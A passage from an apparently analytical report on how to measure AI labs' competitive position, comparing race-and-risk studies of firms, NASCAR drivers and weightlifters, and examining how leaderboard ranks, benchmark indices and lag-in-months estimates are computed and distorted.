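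Lerner's analysis controls for some of the rival explanations that also apply to AI labs, including how much opportunity the technology offered, firms entering and leaving the industry, and difficulty raising money. These controls don't account for differences that a researcher can't record, such as a founder's appetite for risk.

The effect was weaker among firms that made drives for use in their own products, perhaps because having a guaranteed customer made them care less about rivals. Google and Meta also use their AI models in their own products, so they might react less to falling behind than a lab that depends on selling access to its models. If so, a lab's funding source would affect how strongly it responds to its position, as well as how much risk it takes in general. An analysis that assumed the same response for all labs would then produce an average that fits neither group.

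Leaders may also innovate less to protect sales of their existing products, a motive unrelated to being ahead in a race. The economist Igami modelled disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998 and found that established firms delayed innovating because new drives would take sales from their old ones. New entrants had no old products to protect, and this difference explained at least 51% of the gap in when the two groups innovated. In AI, a lab with a popular model could delay a replacement for the same reason, and an outsider might mistake the delay for caution.

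The larger limit is that Lerner measured innovation, which a trailing firm can increase by hiring better engineers or working longer hours, without accepting more risk of harm. The study supports the popular belief that firms try harder when they are behind, but it does not test the accompanying belief that they cut corners to do it.

### Racing drivers

*Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) used data on drivers in the 1990 to 2003 seasons of NASCAR's Winston Cup, an American stock-car championship in which drivers collect points over a season of races. It measured risk-taking by whether a driver crashed in a given race.

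The measure of position is crowding. Crowding from below is the number of lower-ranked drivers close enough to overtake a driver in the standings. For example, two drivers who are both tenth have very different crowding from below if one has five rivals just behind and the other has none. Crowding from above captures the driver's own chances of moving up.

Drivers crashed more often when more rivals threatened their place, and this effect was larger than the effect of having more rivals within reach ahead of them. It was strongest when the order of the drivers changed little from race to race, perhaps because drivers then pay more attention to the few rivals next to them. Drivers were therefore in the most danger when they were about to be overtaken. In an AI race, the leader or any other lab with a close pursuer could be in that position.

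This fits the race models in which a leader cuts safety as the runner-up closes in, and it counts against the idea that risk comes mainly from those trying to catch up. But crashes are an imperfect measure of how much risk drivers choose to take. A driver may crash because of a mechanical fault or another driver's mistake, and may take great risks all season without crashing.

Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski (2012), in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, studied NASCAR races before and during the playoff that decided the championship. Before the playoff, a driver's rank relative to the leader predicted accidents better than the points gap did. That makes sense if a place among the top drivers is worth something, since a driver one point short of the cut-off gets no more than one fifty points short. Whether rank or the size of the gap matters more therefore depends partly on how the contest awards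 its prizes.

### Weightlifters

The cleanest measurements come from weightlifting, where competitors publicly announce the weight they will try before each attempt, which shows how much risk they are taking. Each lifter gets three attempts at the snatch, which raises the bar overhead in one movement, and three at the clean and jerk, which takes two. The heaviest successful lift of each type counts towards the final score. Choosing a heavier weight adds more to the score if the lift succeeds, but makes the lift more likely to fail.

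Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, collected data on 41,550 attempts by 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. They used 27,700 of these attempts to study how lifters' rank after one attempt affected the weight they chose for the next.

The estimates use a separate baseline for every lifter in every competition, so they compare a lifter's choices only with the same lifter's other choices at that event. Strength, temperament and training don't change between one attempt and the next, so they can't explain the result. The method works because ranks move a lot during a competition, with an average gap of 6.4 places between a lifter's best and worst ranks at an event.

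Even with a separate baseline, a lifter's rank depends on whether earlier gambles paid off. To address this problem, Genakos and Pagliero also estimated the effect using only the part of each change in rank that they could predict from earlier attempts, and the estimate was larger.

Lifters took the least risk when leading, more as their rank dropped towards sixth, and less again below that. In sixth place, a lifter chose a weight at least 1.8 kg heavier than in first, a difference of about half the usual increase between attempts. From about seventeenth place down, lifters took no more risk than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts this hump-shaped pattern for hostile competitors, with the most risk among those who are behind but still close enough to win something. The largest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second and between third, the last medal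 place, and fourth, so lifters were responding to the prizes within reach and not only to the number of people ahead of them.

Lifters also chose 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival ahead was close and the rival behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the reverse was true. They took more risk when more than half of the field was within 10 kg of their score. The hump in the effect of rank remained after Genakos and Pagliero controlled for these distances, so rank and distance had separate effects.

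The lifters who were threatened by lower-ranked rivals but had little chance of moving up became more careful, whereas NASCAR drivers under the same threat crashed more. A likely reason is that caution helps a lifter keep their position, since an easier lift is more likely to add to the score, but a driver who slows down gets overtaken. An AI lab that delays a release to do more testing is more like the driver.

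Genakos and Pagliero also observed how often lifts failed, and failure rates are a misleading measure of risk-taking. At a given weight, a lifter was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first, perhaps because leaders feel more pressure. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 points, so the extra 1.8 kg attempted in sixth place lowered it by only about 2 points. Sixth-placed lifters therefore took more risk than leaders but failed less often, by roughly 8 points. Someone who counted only failures would wrongly conclude that leaders took more risk. A count of AI accidents could mislead in the same way, because it depends on both the risks a lab accepts and its skill at avoiding harm.

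The table sets out where each study found the most risk-taking.

| Study | Measure of position | Measure of risk | Where it was highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Steps ahead or behind | Unsafe choices | Behind, after mutual Safe play; ahead, after the player's own Unsafe move |
| Pham and colleagues, GPT-5-nano | Leading, in between or last | Unsafe choices | Last place, with no description of the executive; the lead, with a moderate or risk-loving one |
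| Lerner | Standing relative to the leader | None; the outcome was innovation | Not measured |
| Bothner and colleagues | Number of rivals close below and above | Crashes | Where many lower-ranked rivals were close |
| Genakos and Pagliero | Rank during the competition | Announced weight | Sixth place |

### From lifters and drivers to AI labs

Neither sports study found that risk-taking was highest at the back. A test on AI labs should therefore allow for the possibility that risk-taking doesn't rise steadily as rank falls. Besides rank, it should record each lab's distance to the next lab ahead and behind, and the number of labs within reach. It should also record rivals' latest moves, since the opponent's last move predicted people's choices better than the gap did. Weightlifters took the most risk in sixth place because medals were close, so there is no reason to expect risk-taking to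 peak at the same rank among AI labs.

The small number of AI labs is a serious obstacle to making the same comparison. Genakos and Pagliero could compare athletes with themselves because they had data on thousands of athletes, whose ranks changed within a single event while almost everything else stayed the same. The main safety index covers nine labs, and their positions change over months in which they also hire staff, raise money and face new laws. Comparing a lab with its own past controls for its founding culture, but not for those changes.

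A weightlifter and a coach can agree on a heavier weight in a minute, but a lab's decision to shorten testing may involve executives, researchers, lawyers and investors who disagree about the danger and about how far behind the lab is. This could weaken the response to falling behind or delay it by months, so a researcher who compared risk and position in the same month might find no link between them. Of the five studies in the table, only one, Lerner's, observed firms, and it did not measure risk.

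The harm from failure also falls on different people. A failed lift harms only the lifter's own chances, and a setback in the experiment affects only the player who suffers it. If a criminal uses a poorly guarded AI model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the race. Labs bear some of it through lawsuits and lost customers, but not all of it, so they have weaker reasons for caution than a lifter does, both when they are ahead and when they are behind. The difference in caution between leaders and laggards may or may not be larger among labs, depending on whether a lab that is behind has less to lose from a scandal than one that is ahead.

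Weightlifters know they have six attempts and that three people will win medals, and the players in the experiment knew the prize and the chance that each round would be the last. But AI labs have no agreed finish line. One lab may think that the first company to automate AI research will win everything, while another expects several companies to share a large market for decades. Falling six months behind could be a disaster worth taking risks to avoid for the first lab, but only a bad year for the second. So two labs that are equally far behind might behave differently even if both responded rationally to their position.

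Lifters can also see their position on a public board, while an AI lab has to infer its own from benchmark scores, customers' choices and guesses about rivals' unreleased models. The lab may misjudge its position as badly as American officials did in the missile race.

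## What do leaderboard ranks measure?

A leaderboard, a public table that ranks AI models from best to worst, is the closest thing AI labs have to a weightlifting scoreboard. Some leaderboards use votes from people who compare models' answers, and others average models' scores on a set of tests. Anyone can look up a rank for free, so ranks are the obvious first measure of race position.

### Votes turned into scores

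The best-known voting leaderboard is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site picks two unnamed models to answer it. The visitor then picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't sway the voter. If voters become harder to please over the years, that also has little effect on the ranking, because a strict voter is strict with both answers.

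Simply counting wins would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Each AI model has a strength, and its chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both models' strengths. On Arena's scale, 400 points mean a tenfold difference in strength, which gives:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

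A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads another by 400 points should win 91% of their contests. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 17 points gives 52%, barely better than a coin toss.

A 17-point difference in score can still separate two models by several places. In March 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling Arena that they were the same (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them, so someone who looked only at the ranks could have wrongly concluded that one copy was better.

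The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's strength, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. This assumption can fail when one model is better at code and another at conversation, because the winner then depends on what visitors ask.

### Averages over tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, not public votes. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

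Two models that tied in November show how the average works. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives both Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 a score of 36. On a test of factual knowledge, Muse Ember answered 21.1% of questions correctly and Haiku 34.7%. Accuracy on this test has a weight of 10%, so the difference lowered Muse Ember's index score by 1.4 points. But Muse Ember declined to answer most of the questions, which halved the rate at which it made things up. That rate has a weight of 5%, so the improvement added back about 0.9 points. Different weights would have put one lab ahead of the other.

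Some of these choices let safety affect a developer's measured position. A model gets no credit for an office task if it breaks one of the task's rules, so careful behaviour can raise its score. Safeguards can also lower a score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic's system flagged some requests as unsafe and passed them to an older model, which produced about 4% of the output. If the older model did worse on those requests, the safeguard lowered Anthropic's score. The effect is probably small, since Artificial Analysis considers the effect of blocked questions immaterial, but it can still decide who comes first in a near tie.

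The judges could also favour some labs. The judges for the office-work evaluation with the largest weight are models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three labs at the top of the table. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to limit favouritism towards any one family of models, but this wouldn't correct for a bias that the three families share and other labs' models lack.

### What a rank leaves out

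Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Intelligence Index in November 2026, against 65 for Anthropic, 62 for OpenAI and 60 for Google. Ranked 1 to 4, the labs appear evenly spaced, but Google's lead over Meta is eight times OpenAI's lead over Google. In the race models, a lab could overtake a rival slightly ahead of it by cutting corners, but has little hope of overtaking one far ahead that way.

Small gaps between scores may be due to random error. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a lab that is truly one point behind another would score higher 32% of the time, and a lab three points behind would score higher 8% of the time. A lab 21 points behind, as Meta was behind Anthropic, would practically never score higher. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) called a score of 61 "effectively tied" with a score of 60, although the table still ranked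 one model first.

Epoch AI publishes a margin of error with each score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3, with a range of 158.4 to 170.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, with a range of 158.2 to 169.2. The ranges are almost the same, so the order of the two models is close to arbitrary.

Overlapping ranges don't always mean a tie, though. The range for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also overlaps with Fable 5's, even though GLM-5.2 scored eight points lower. Models that take the same tests share some of the same errors, and those errors cancel out when one score is subtracted from another. The uncertainty in the difference between two scores is therefore a better guide than whether their ranges overlap. Bogaart and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

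Rank also depends on whether the table ranks models or labs. In September, Anthropic's models held the top three places on the Intelligence Index with 66, 63 and 62, and the best models from OpenAI and xAI followed with 61 each. OpenAI was therefore joint fourth in a list of models but joint second in a list of labs. In the list of models, OpenAI would fall whenever Anthropic added another model that outscored OpenAI's best, even if it was weaker than Anthropic's own best.

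A developer's rank can also depend on the choice of leaderboard. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, using scores from *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee).

| Scale | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | 61 | 66 | Anthropic |
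| Artificial Analysis, coding agents | 67 | 70 | Anthropic |
| ECI, all benchmarks | 166 | 164 | OpenAI |
| ECI, software engineering only | 164 | 167 | Anthropic |

OpenAI led the overall ECI largely because of mathematics, where it scored a record 170. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was similarly uneven. It ranked first on Kan and colleagues' benchmark, but they called it bad at software engineering.

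Ranks have one advantage over scores, which all move when Artificial Analysis changes its tests. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at its launch, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* now lists it at 50. Anthropic's best score was 64.9 in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but 61 in July, even though it had released a model that ranked slightly above its older one. The older model's score had dropped to 60. A researcher who copied scores from each month's announcements would conclude that Anthropic had got worse, although it ranked first both times.

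### How long a rank lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the next-longest lead had lasted a little over three months. The lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

The seven-week figure is per model, so it exaggerates how often labs change places. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with an ECI score of 157.9 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April with 161.3. Anthropic's main release between them, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 156.3, so by these scores OpenAI's new model overtook its own previous one rather than a competitor's.

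Even so, a yearly safety grade can't be matched to a single rank. If each model led for seven weeks, about seven would lead in a year, and about four would lead between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. Averaging the ranks would hide differences that matter. A lab that is first for half the year and fifth for the other half has the same average as one that is third all year, but most of the race models predict that the two would behave differently. Rank is better matched to individual decisions, such as how long a lab tested a particular model.

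Releasing a model also changes its developer's rank. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) placed it fourth. Meta had released nothing comparable for a year, so the staff who planned Muse Spark's safety tests were working at a lab that was well behind. A dataset that used launch-day ranks would record their decisions as those of a lab in fourth place. It should instead use the rank from before the release, ideally from when managers set the testing schedule.

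### How labs raise their own rank

Labs can also influence their leaderboard rank. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some labs test many unnamed versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4. They found one from the small startup Reka and none from universities.

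Picking the best of many scores raises the reported score even if all the versions are equally good. The margins on the two identical copies imply a random error with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Among 27 identical copies, the highest-scoring one would on average score about 22 points above the true value. Real differences between versions add to this boost. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well on internal tests, the versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. Their simulations suggest gains of 50 to 100 points, but the size is uncertain because the paper gives the larger gain for 10 versions and the smaller one for 20.

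Labs also learn from the prompts visitors write. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Singh and colleagues trained a model with and without Arena data and tested both versions on prompts similar to Arena's. Adding the data raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks. A lab can therefore climb the leaderboard without making a generally better model.

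Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a lab whose models compete on Arena, as the paper states. Arena's organisers disputed the paper's conclusions, replying that any developer could test models before release, that they had described the practice publicly, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody else could try. They did agree to revise how the site chooses which models to show. Equal access wouldn't remove the statistical problem, because whoever tests the most versions still gains the most. Counting only votes cast after a developer has chosen a version would reduce the part of that gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from the version being better at pleasing Arena's voters.

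A model's leaderboard rank can differ greatly from that of the released product. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena was tuned for conversation and ranked second in April 2025. The version people could download ranked 32nd. Arena tightened its rules, saying that Meta had misread its policy. Arena has since become a company that sells evaluations to labs, so it has a commercial interest in keeping them as customers.

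### Do labs that are behind have more reason to do this?

A lab that has lost ground needs to persuade investors and recruits that it is catching up, and a high rank is an easy way to do it. If the lab is behind on capability, it can advertise a ranking on which it does better. Meta's position before Llama 4 fits this account, as does its choice of ranking in November 2026, when Muse Wonder was 21 points behind the leader. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) pointed out that no model on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard scored higher than Muse Ember at a lower cost per task.

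But leaders also compete for rank. Google took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it on the 21st with another version of its model. Singh and colleagues think such quick reversals are unlikely unless a lab is testing several versions at once. A 20-point boost matters most to a lab in a near tie and does little for one that is 200 points behind. Meta, Google and Amazon, which all have large businesses outside AI, used private testing the most, while small labs that were behind, such as Reka, hardly used it. The distortion in early 2025 therefore followed size and funding at least as closely as position, and size and funding are two of the rival explanations for differences in safety.

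If lagging labs inflate their scores more than leaders do, they look closer to the front than they are. Suppose a lab is 50 points behind and takes 5 extra units of risk because of it, or 0.1 units per point. If its inflated score puts it only 30 points behind, the estimate becomes 0.17 units per point, which exaggerates the effect of position.

A lab's founding culture may make it willing both to cut corners on safety and to game leaderboards. Its inflated score would then place it just behind the leader, while more scrupulous laggards would appear further back. Risk-taking would appear highest among labs close behind the leader, which is the hump that *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts, even if position had no effect on risk-taking.

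### Tied on benchmarks, apart at work

A near tie can also hide a large difference. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

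The next round, in November, covered newer models from both labs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but on Epoch AI's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark results can differ from performance at work because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and labs sometimes train models for them. The work tasks require a model to find out what it needs to know and to use several tools. These tasks all come from one research organisation, so they are a narrow sample, and a law firm or a hospital might find a different gap. Still, a customer with similar work would see a clear leader where the index shows a tie, and OpenAI could lose that customer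 without falling behind on the index.

### When rank is the right measure

A rank doesn't have to be accurate to affect a lab's decisions. The United States built missiles in response to a Soviet lead that didn't exist, and an executive who sees the lab drop from first to third may order a faster release even if the three scores are within the margin of error. If investors ask about the ranking or customers choose from the top of the list, the pressure on the lab comes from the published rank, including its errors. Correcting those errors would make the data worse for measuring that pressure, because nobody at the lab saw the corrected figures.

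In NASCAR, where places in the playoff depended on rank, drivers' rank predicted accidents better than their points did. AI labs don't compete for playoff places, but being first brings them publicity that being a close second doesn't. Artificial Analysis announced Claude Fable 5 under a headline that put it at number one, and Singh and colleagues say Arena has great influence on the media.

A study of the pressure that a public ranking puts on a lab should use the rank that was public when the lab made its decision, from a leaderboard that its managers are known to follow. Press releases can help identify that leaderboard, although a lab will mostly mention the ones on which it does well. Internal messages, such as those disclosed in lawsuits, would be better evidence. Rank is much less useful for studying whether a lab cuts testing because it thinks it can still catch up. That decision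 depends on how much time the lab would have to save, and a lab in second place may be a week or a year behind.

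## How is a lag in months calculated, and how far can it be trusted?

Researchers calculate a lab's lag in months by placing AI models on a common capability scale and converting differences on that scale into time. Most published lags start from Epoch AI's index, the ECI. Choices at both steps can change the estimated lag by two months or more. That is a large error if, as in the earlier example of a race, a lab could gain only two months by skipping all its safety work.

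### Putting different tests on one scale

Old and new models rarely take the same tests. Strong models now get nearly full marks on the tests of 2023, and the models of 2023 would get close to zero on the hardest tests of today. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by using a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α* (*C* − *D*)))

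Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope *α* measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The formula can compare two models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard test, and each scored 50%. A third model took both tests, scoring 82% on the easy one and 18% on the hard one. If *α* is 1.5 for both tests, the third model's capability is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's. The hard test is then two units harder, and because the old and new models each scored 50%, the new model is two units more capable.

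A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and they left out models with three results or fewer. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would not change its predictions. Neither would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing two scores, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

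Every other score depends on the whole collection of results and can change when Epoch AI adds new ones. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's table with data up to May 2026 and 152.6 in the table with data up to August, a drop of 2.5 points, or about two months. Small leads can also reverse. ProPakistani (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had passed GPT-5.5 Pro by a point, and the August table has Claude Fable 5 ahead by 0.8, but GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead in the scores compared earlier.

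The error margins are also wide when expressed in months. Epoch AI fits the index with a Bayesian model, which produces many plausible versions of the scale instead of a single best one (*Domain-specific ECI*). In the August table, xAI's Grok 4.5 scores 153.9, with a 90% interval from 152.4 to 155.9. At the frontier's recent pace, that interval is almost three months wide.

### Three ways to turn a score into months

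A lab's lag usually means the time since the frontier was at the lab's current score. The frontier moves in jumps, so it has rarely been at exactly that score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes three solutions. The example of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, shows how they differ. It scores 157.33 in the August table.

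One solution is to count from the date when the frontier first passed Kimi K3's score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did that on 5 March with 158.55 points, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind. This is the shortest reasonable estimate, because it treats Kimi K3 as level with the frontier until the day a better model came out.

Another method is to count from the last frontier model that Kimi K3 beats, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.22 and came out on 5 February. This gives a lag of 5.3 months. Kimi K3's score is a little less than halfway between those of the two OpenAI models, and counting from the date the same fraction of the way between their releases gives a lag of 4.9 months.

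The last method is to draw a straight line through the scores of successive frontier models. A line through the 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026 rises 14.2 points a year, or 1.18 a month. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, the line was at 163.39. Kimi K3 scored 6.06 points below that, which at 1.18 points a month is a lag of 5.1 months.

| Method | Kimi K3's lag at release |
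|---|---|
| Since the frontier first passed its score | 4.4 months |
| Since the last frontier model it beats | 5.3 months |
| In proportion between those two dates | 4.9 months |
| Trend line | 5.1 months |

scaling01 had only a preliminary score of 155.53 to work with. The two dates came out the same, since Kimi K3 was already between the same two OpenAI models, but the proportional estimate was 5.3 months. Comparing fitted lines for Chinese and American models gave 6.1. A correction of less than two points therefore left the simplest measures alone and moved the more refined one by almost half a month.

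scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat overestimates and underestimates alike and show whether a gap is growing. But a line assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the ECI is like IQ in this respect, since the size of its steps comes from modelling assumptions. The date when the frontier first passed a score doesn't depend on those steps. It depends only on which model is better, so it would stay the same if someone stretched one part of the scale and squeezed another.

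A straight line also hides changes in pace. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress roughly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale, or from roughly 8 to 16 ECI points a year. An 8-point gap would therefore have been a lag of about 11 months at the old pace and about 6 at the new one. A study that applies one rate across several years would get the early lags wrong.

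All of these methods measure how long ago the leader was at the lagging lab's present level. A lab deciding whether to cut corners cares more about how long it will need to reach the leader's present level. The two periods are equal only if the lab improves as fast as the leader did. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, in March 2027. That forward-looking lag of 11 months is twice the backward-looking one. It is closer to what the race models describe, but it is a forecast, with a range of about 9 to 14 months.

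### Why did an eight-point gap count as four months?

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were 8 points behind the best closed ones on average, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. If the frontier advances 15 points a year, a common round figure, 8 points equal 6.4 months. But Epoch AI's own figure for the lag was four months.

A faster frontier explains only 0.6 months of the 2.4-month difference. In the August table, the frontier rose from GPT-5's 150.00 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71 in April 2026. That is 11.71 points in 8.5 months, or 1.38 a month. At that pace, 8 points take 5.8 months.

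Most of the rest comes from Epoch AI's definition of catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated every score. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so an open model could count as level even if it was probably somewhat worse. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months, close to the 5.8 that the frontier's pace implies.

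Even a small tolerance for score differences can change the lag. On 1 January 2026, the best open model was DeepSeek-V3.2, with 146.47 points. The frontier had first passed that score 8.5 months earlier, with OpenAI's o3 at 147.06. If models within one point of each other count as equal, the frontier first passed DeepSeek with o3-pro, at 147.51, and the lag falls to 6.7 months. Ignoring o3's 0.6-point lead shortens the lag by almost two months because the frontier did not advance for most of that time.

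The 5% rule is suitable for estimating when open models might have caught up, but it would distort a comparison between labs. A score based on fewer test results is less certain, so it is more likely to come out ahead by chance in 5% of the recalculations. A lab whose models had taken few tests would therefore look closer to the frontier than an equally good lab with many results. A study of race position and safety should use the strict rule or a trend line.

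### Groups and single labs

Epoch AI also compared countries and found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was on average seven months behind the best American one, with a lag that ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. For open models, Epoch AI had calculated an average lag of three months up to October 2025, slightly less than the 2026 figure of four months.

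These figures don't show that Chinese models are three months further behind than open ones. Epoch AI treated models within one point as equal when comparing countries, but used the looser 5% rule for open models in 2026. The two comparisons also cover different periods. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, so the two groups contain many of the same models.

A group's lag is based on its best model on each day, which may come from a different lab every few months. Testing the hypothesis requires a lag for each lab. The table gives three versions of this lag for the labs in the *AI Safety Index*, calculated from the scores and dates in Epoch AI's August table. A negative lag means the model was above the trend line.

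| Lab | Best score by 1 August 2026 | Lag when that model came out (trend line) | Lag on 1 August (trend line) | Months since the frontier passed the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | −1.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 154.6 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek | 154.4 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Meta | 154.3 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| xAI | 153.9 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
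| Alibaba | 153.6 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Z.ai | 152.0 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Mistral | 142.5 | 15.1 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

Anthropic had the best released model on 1 August but was 1.3 months behind the trend line, because the line kept rising while no lab had set a new record since June. Five labs share a lag of 7.7 months in the last column because their scores all fall between those of two successive frontier models, from November and December 2025. The trend line separates these five labs by up to 0.9 months, much less than the three-month margin on Grok 4.5's score alone. The data therefore support three clear groups: two labs at the front, six labs about 8 to 10 months behind, and Mistral about a year and a half behind.

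### The sawtooth

A lab's lag grows by a month every month until it releases a better model, and then it drops immediately. A plot of the lag over time therefore has a sawtooth shape.

Anthropic was 3.9 months behind the trend line when it released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. It released nothing better for four months, and by 24 February 2025 it was 8.0 months behind. That day it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cut the lag to 1.6 months. The drop was smaller, from 5.4 months to 2.3, if the lag is counted from the dates when the frontier first passed each score.

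Anthropic's measured lag fell by six months on 24 February because the method counts progress only when a model is released. Its engineers had been improving the new model all winter, while the public record showed the lab falling steadily behind.

The day a researcher picks can therefore decide the result. Alibaba was seventh of the nine labs on 1 August 2026 and moved up to third the next day, when it released Qwen 3.8 Max, which scored 156.4. Google DeepMind's lag grew from 2.6 months when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February to 8.0 months by August, because the smaller models it released in between scored no higher.

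Averaging the lag over a whole period smooths out these jumps. Anthropic's lag averaged 5.9 months between its October and February releases. An average like this suits a yearly safety grade, but it hides how much more pressure the lab may have faced at the end of the period than at the start.

For a single decision, the lag shortly before release is a better measure, as is the rank shortly before release. xAI was 9.3 months behind on the day before it released Grok 4.5, the model with the missing transparency reports, and 7.8 months behind on release day. The 9.3-month figure reflects xAI's position while it was preparing the release. It probably still overstates how far behind xAI's managers felt, since they already had Grok 4.5 and knew roughly how good it was.

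Lag at release measures how competitive the new model was. It is a bad measure of pressure because extra safety work lengthens it, as the delay to GPT-5.6 did for OpenAI. scaling01 suggests that American labs test more thoroughly than Chinese ones and that this could hide another month of the American lead.

### Does the index underrate Claude?

A single scale works reasonably well because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The rankings differ enough that labs could still specialise in particular skills.

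Anthropic appears to have done so. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for the patterns that explain most of the differences between models' scores. The largest was general capability, which accounted for about half of the variation. The next was being good at tasks that involve acting on a computer but worse at vision and mathematics. The five models that fitted it best were all Claude models. This second pattern was only just stronger than random data would produce, so it is weak evidence on its own.

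Similarly, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on a benchmark of real software problems, and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the advantage in software has lasted through most generations of Claude, while the weakness in mathematics may be shrinking.

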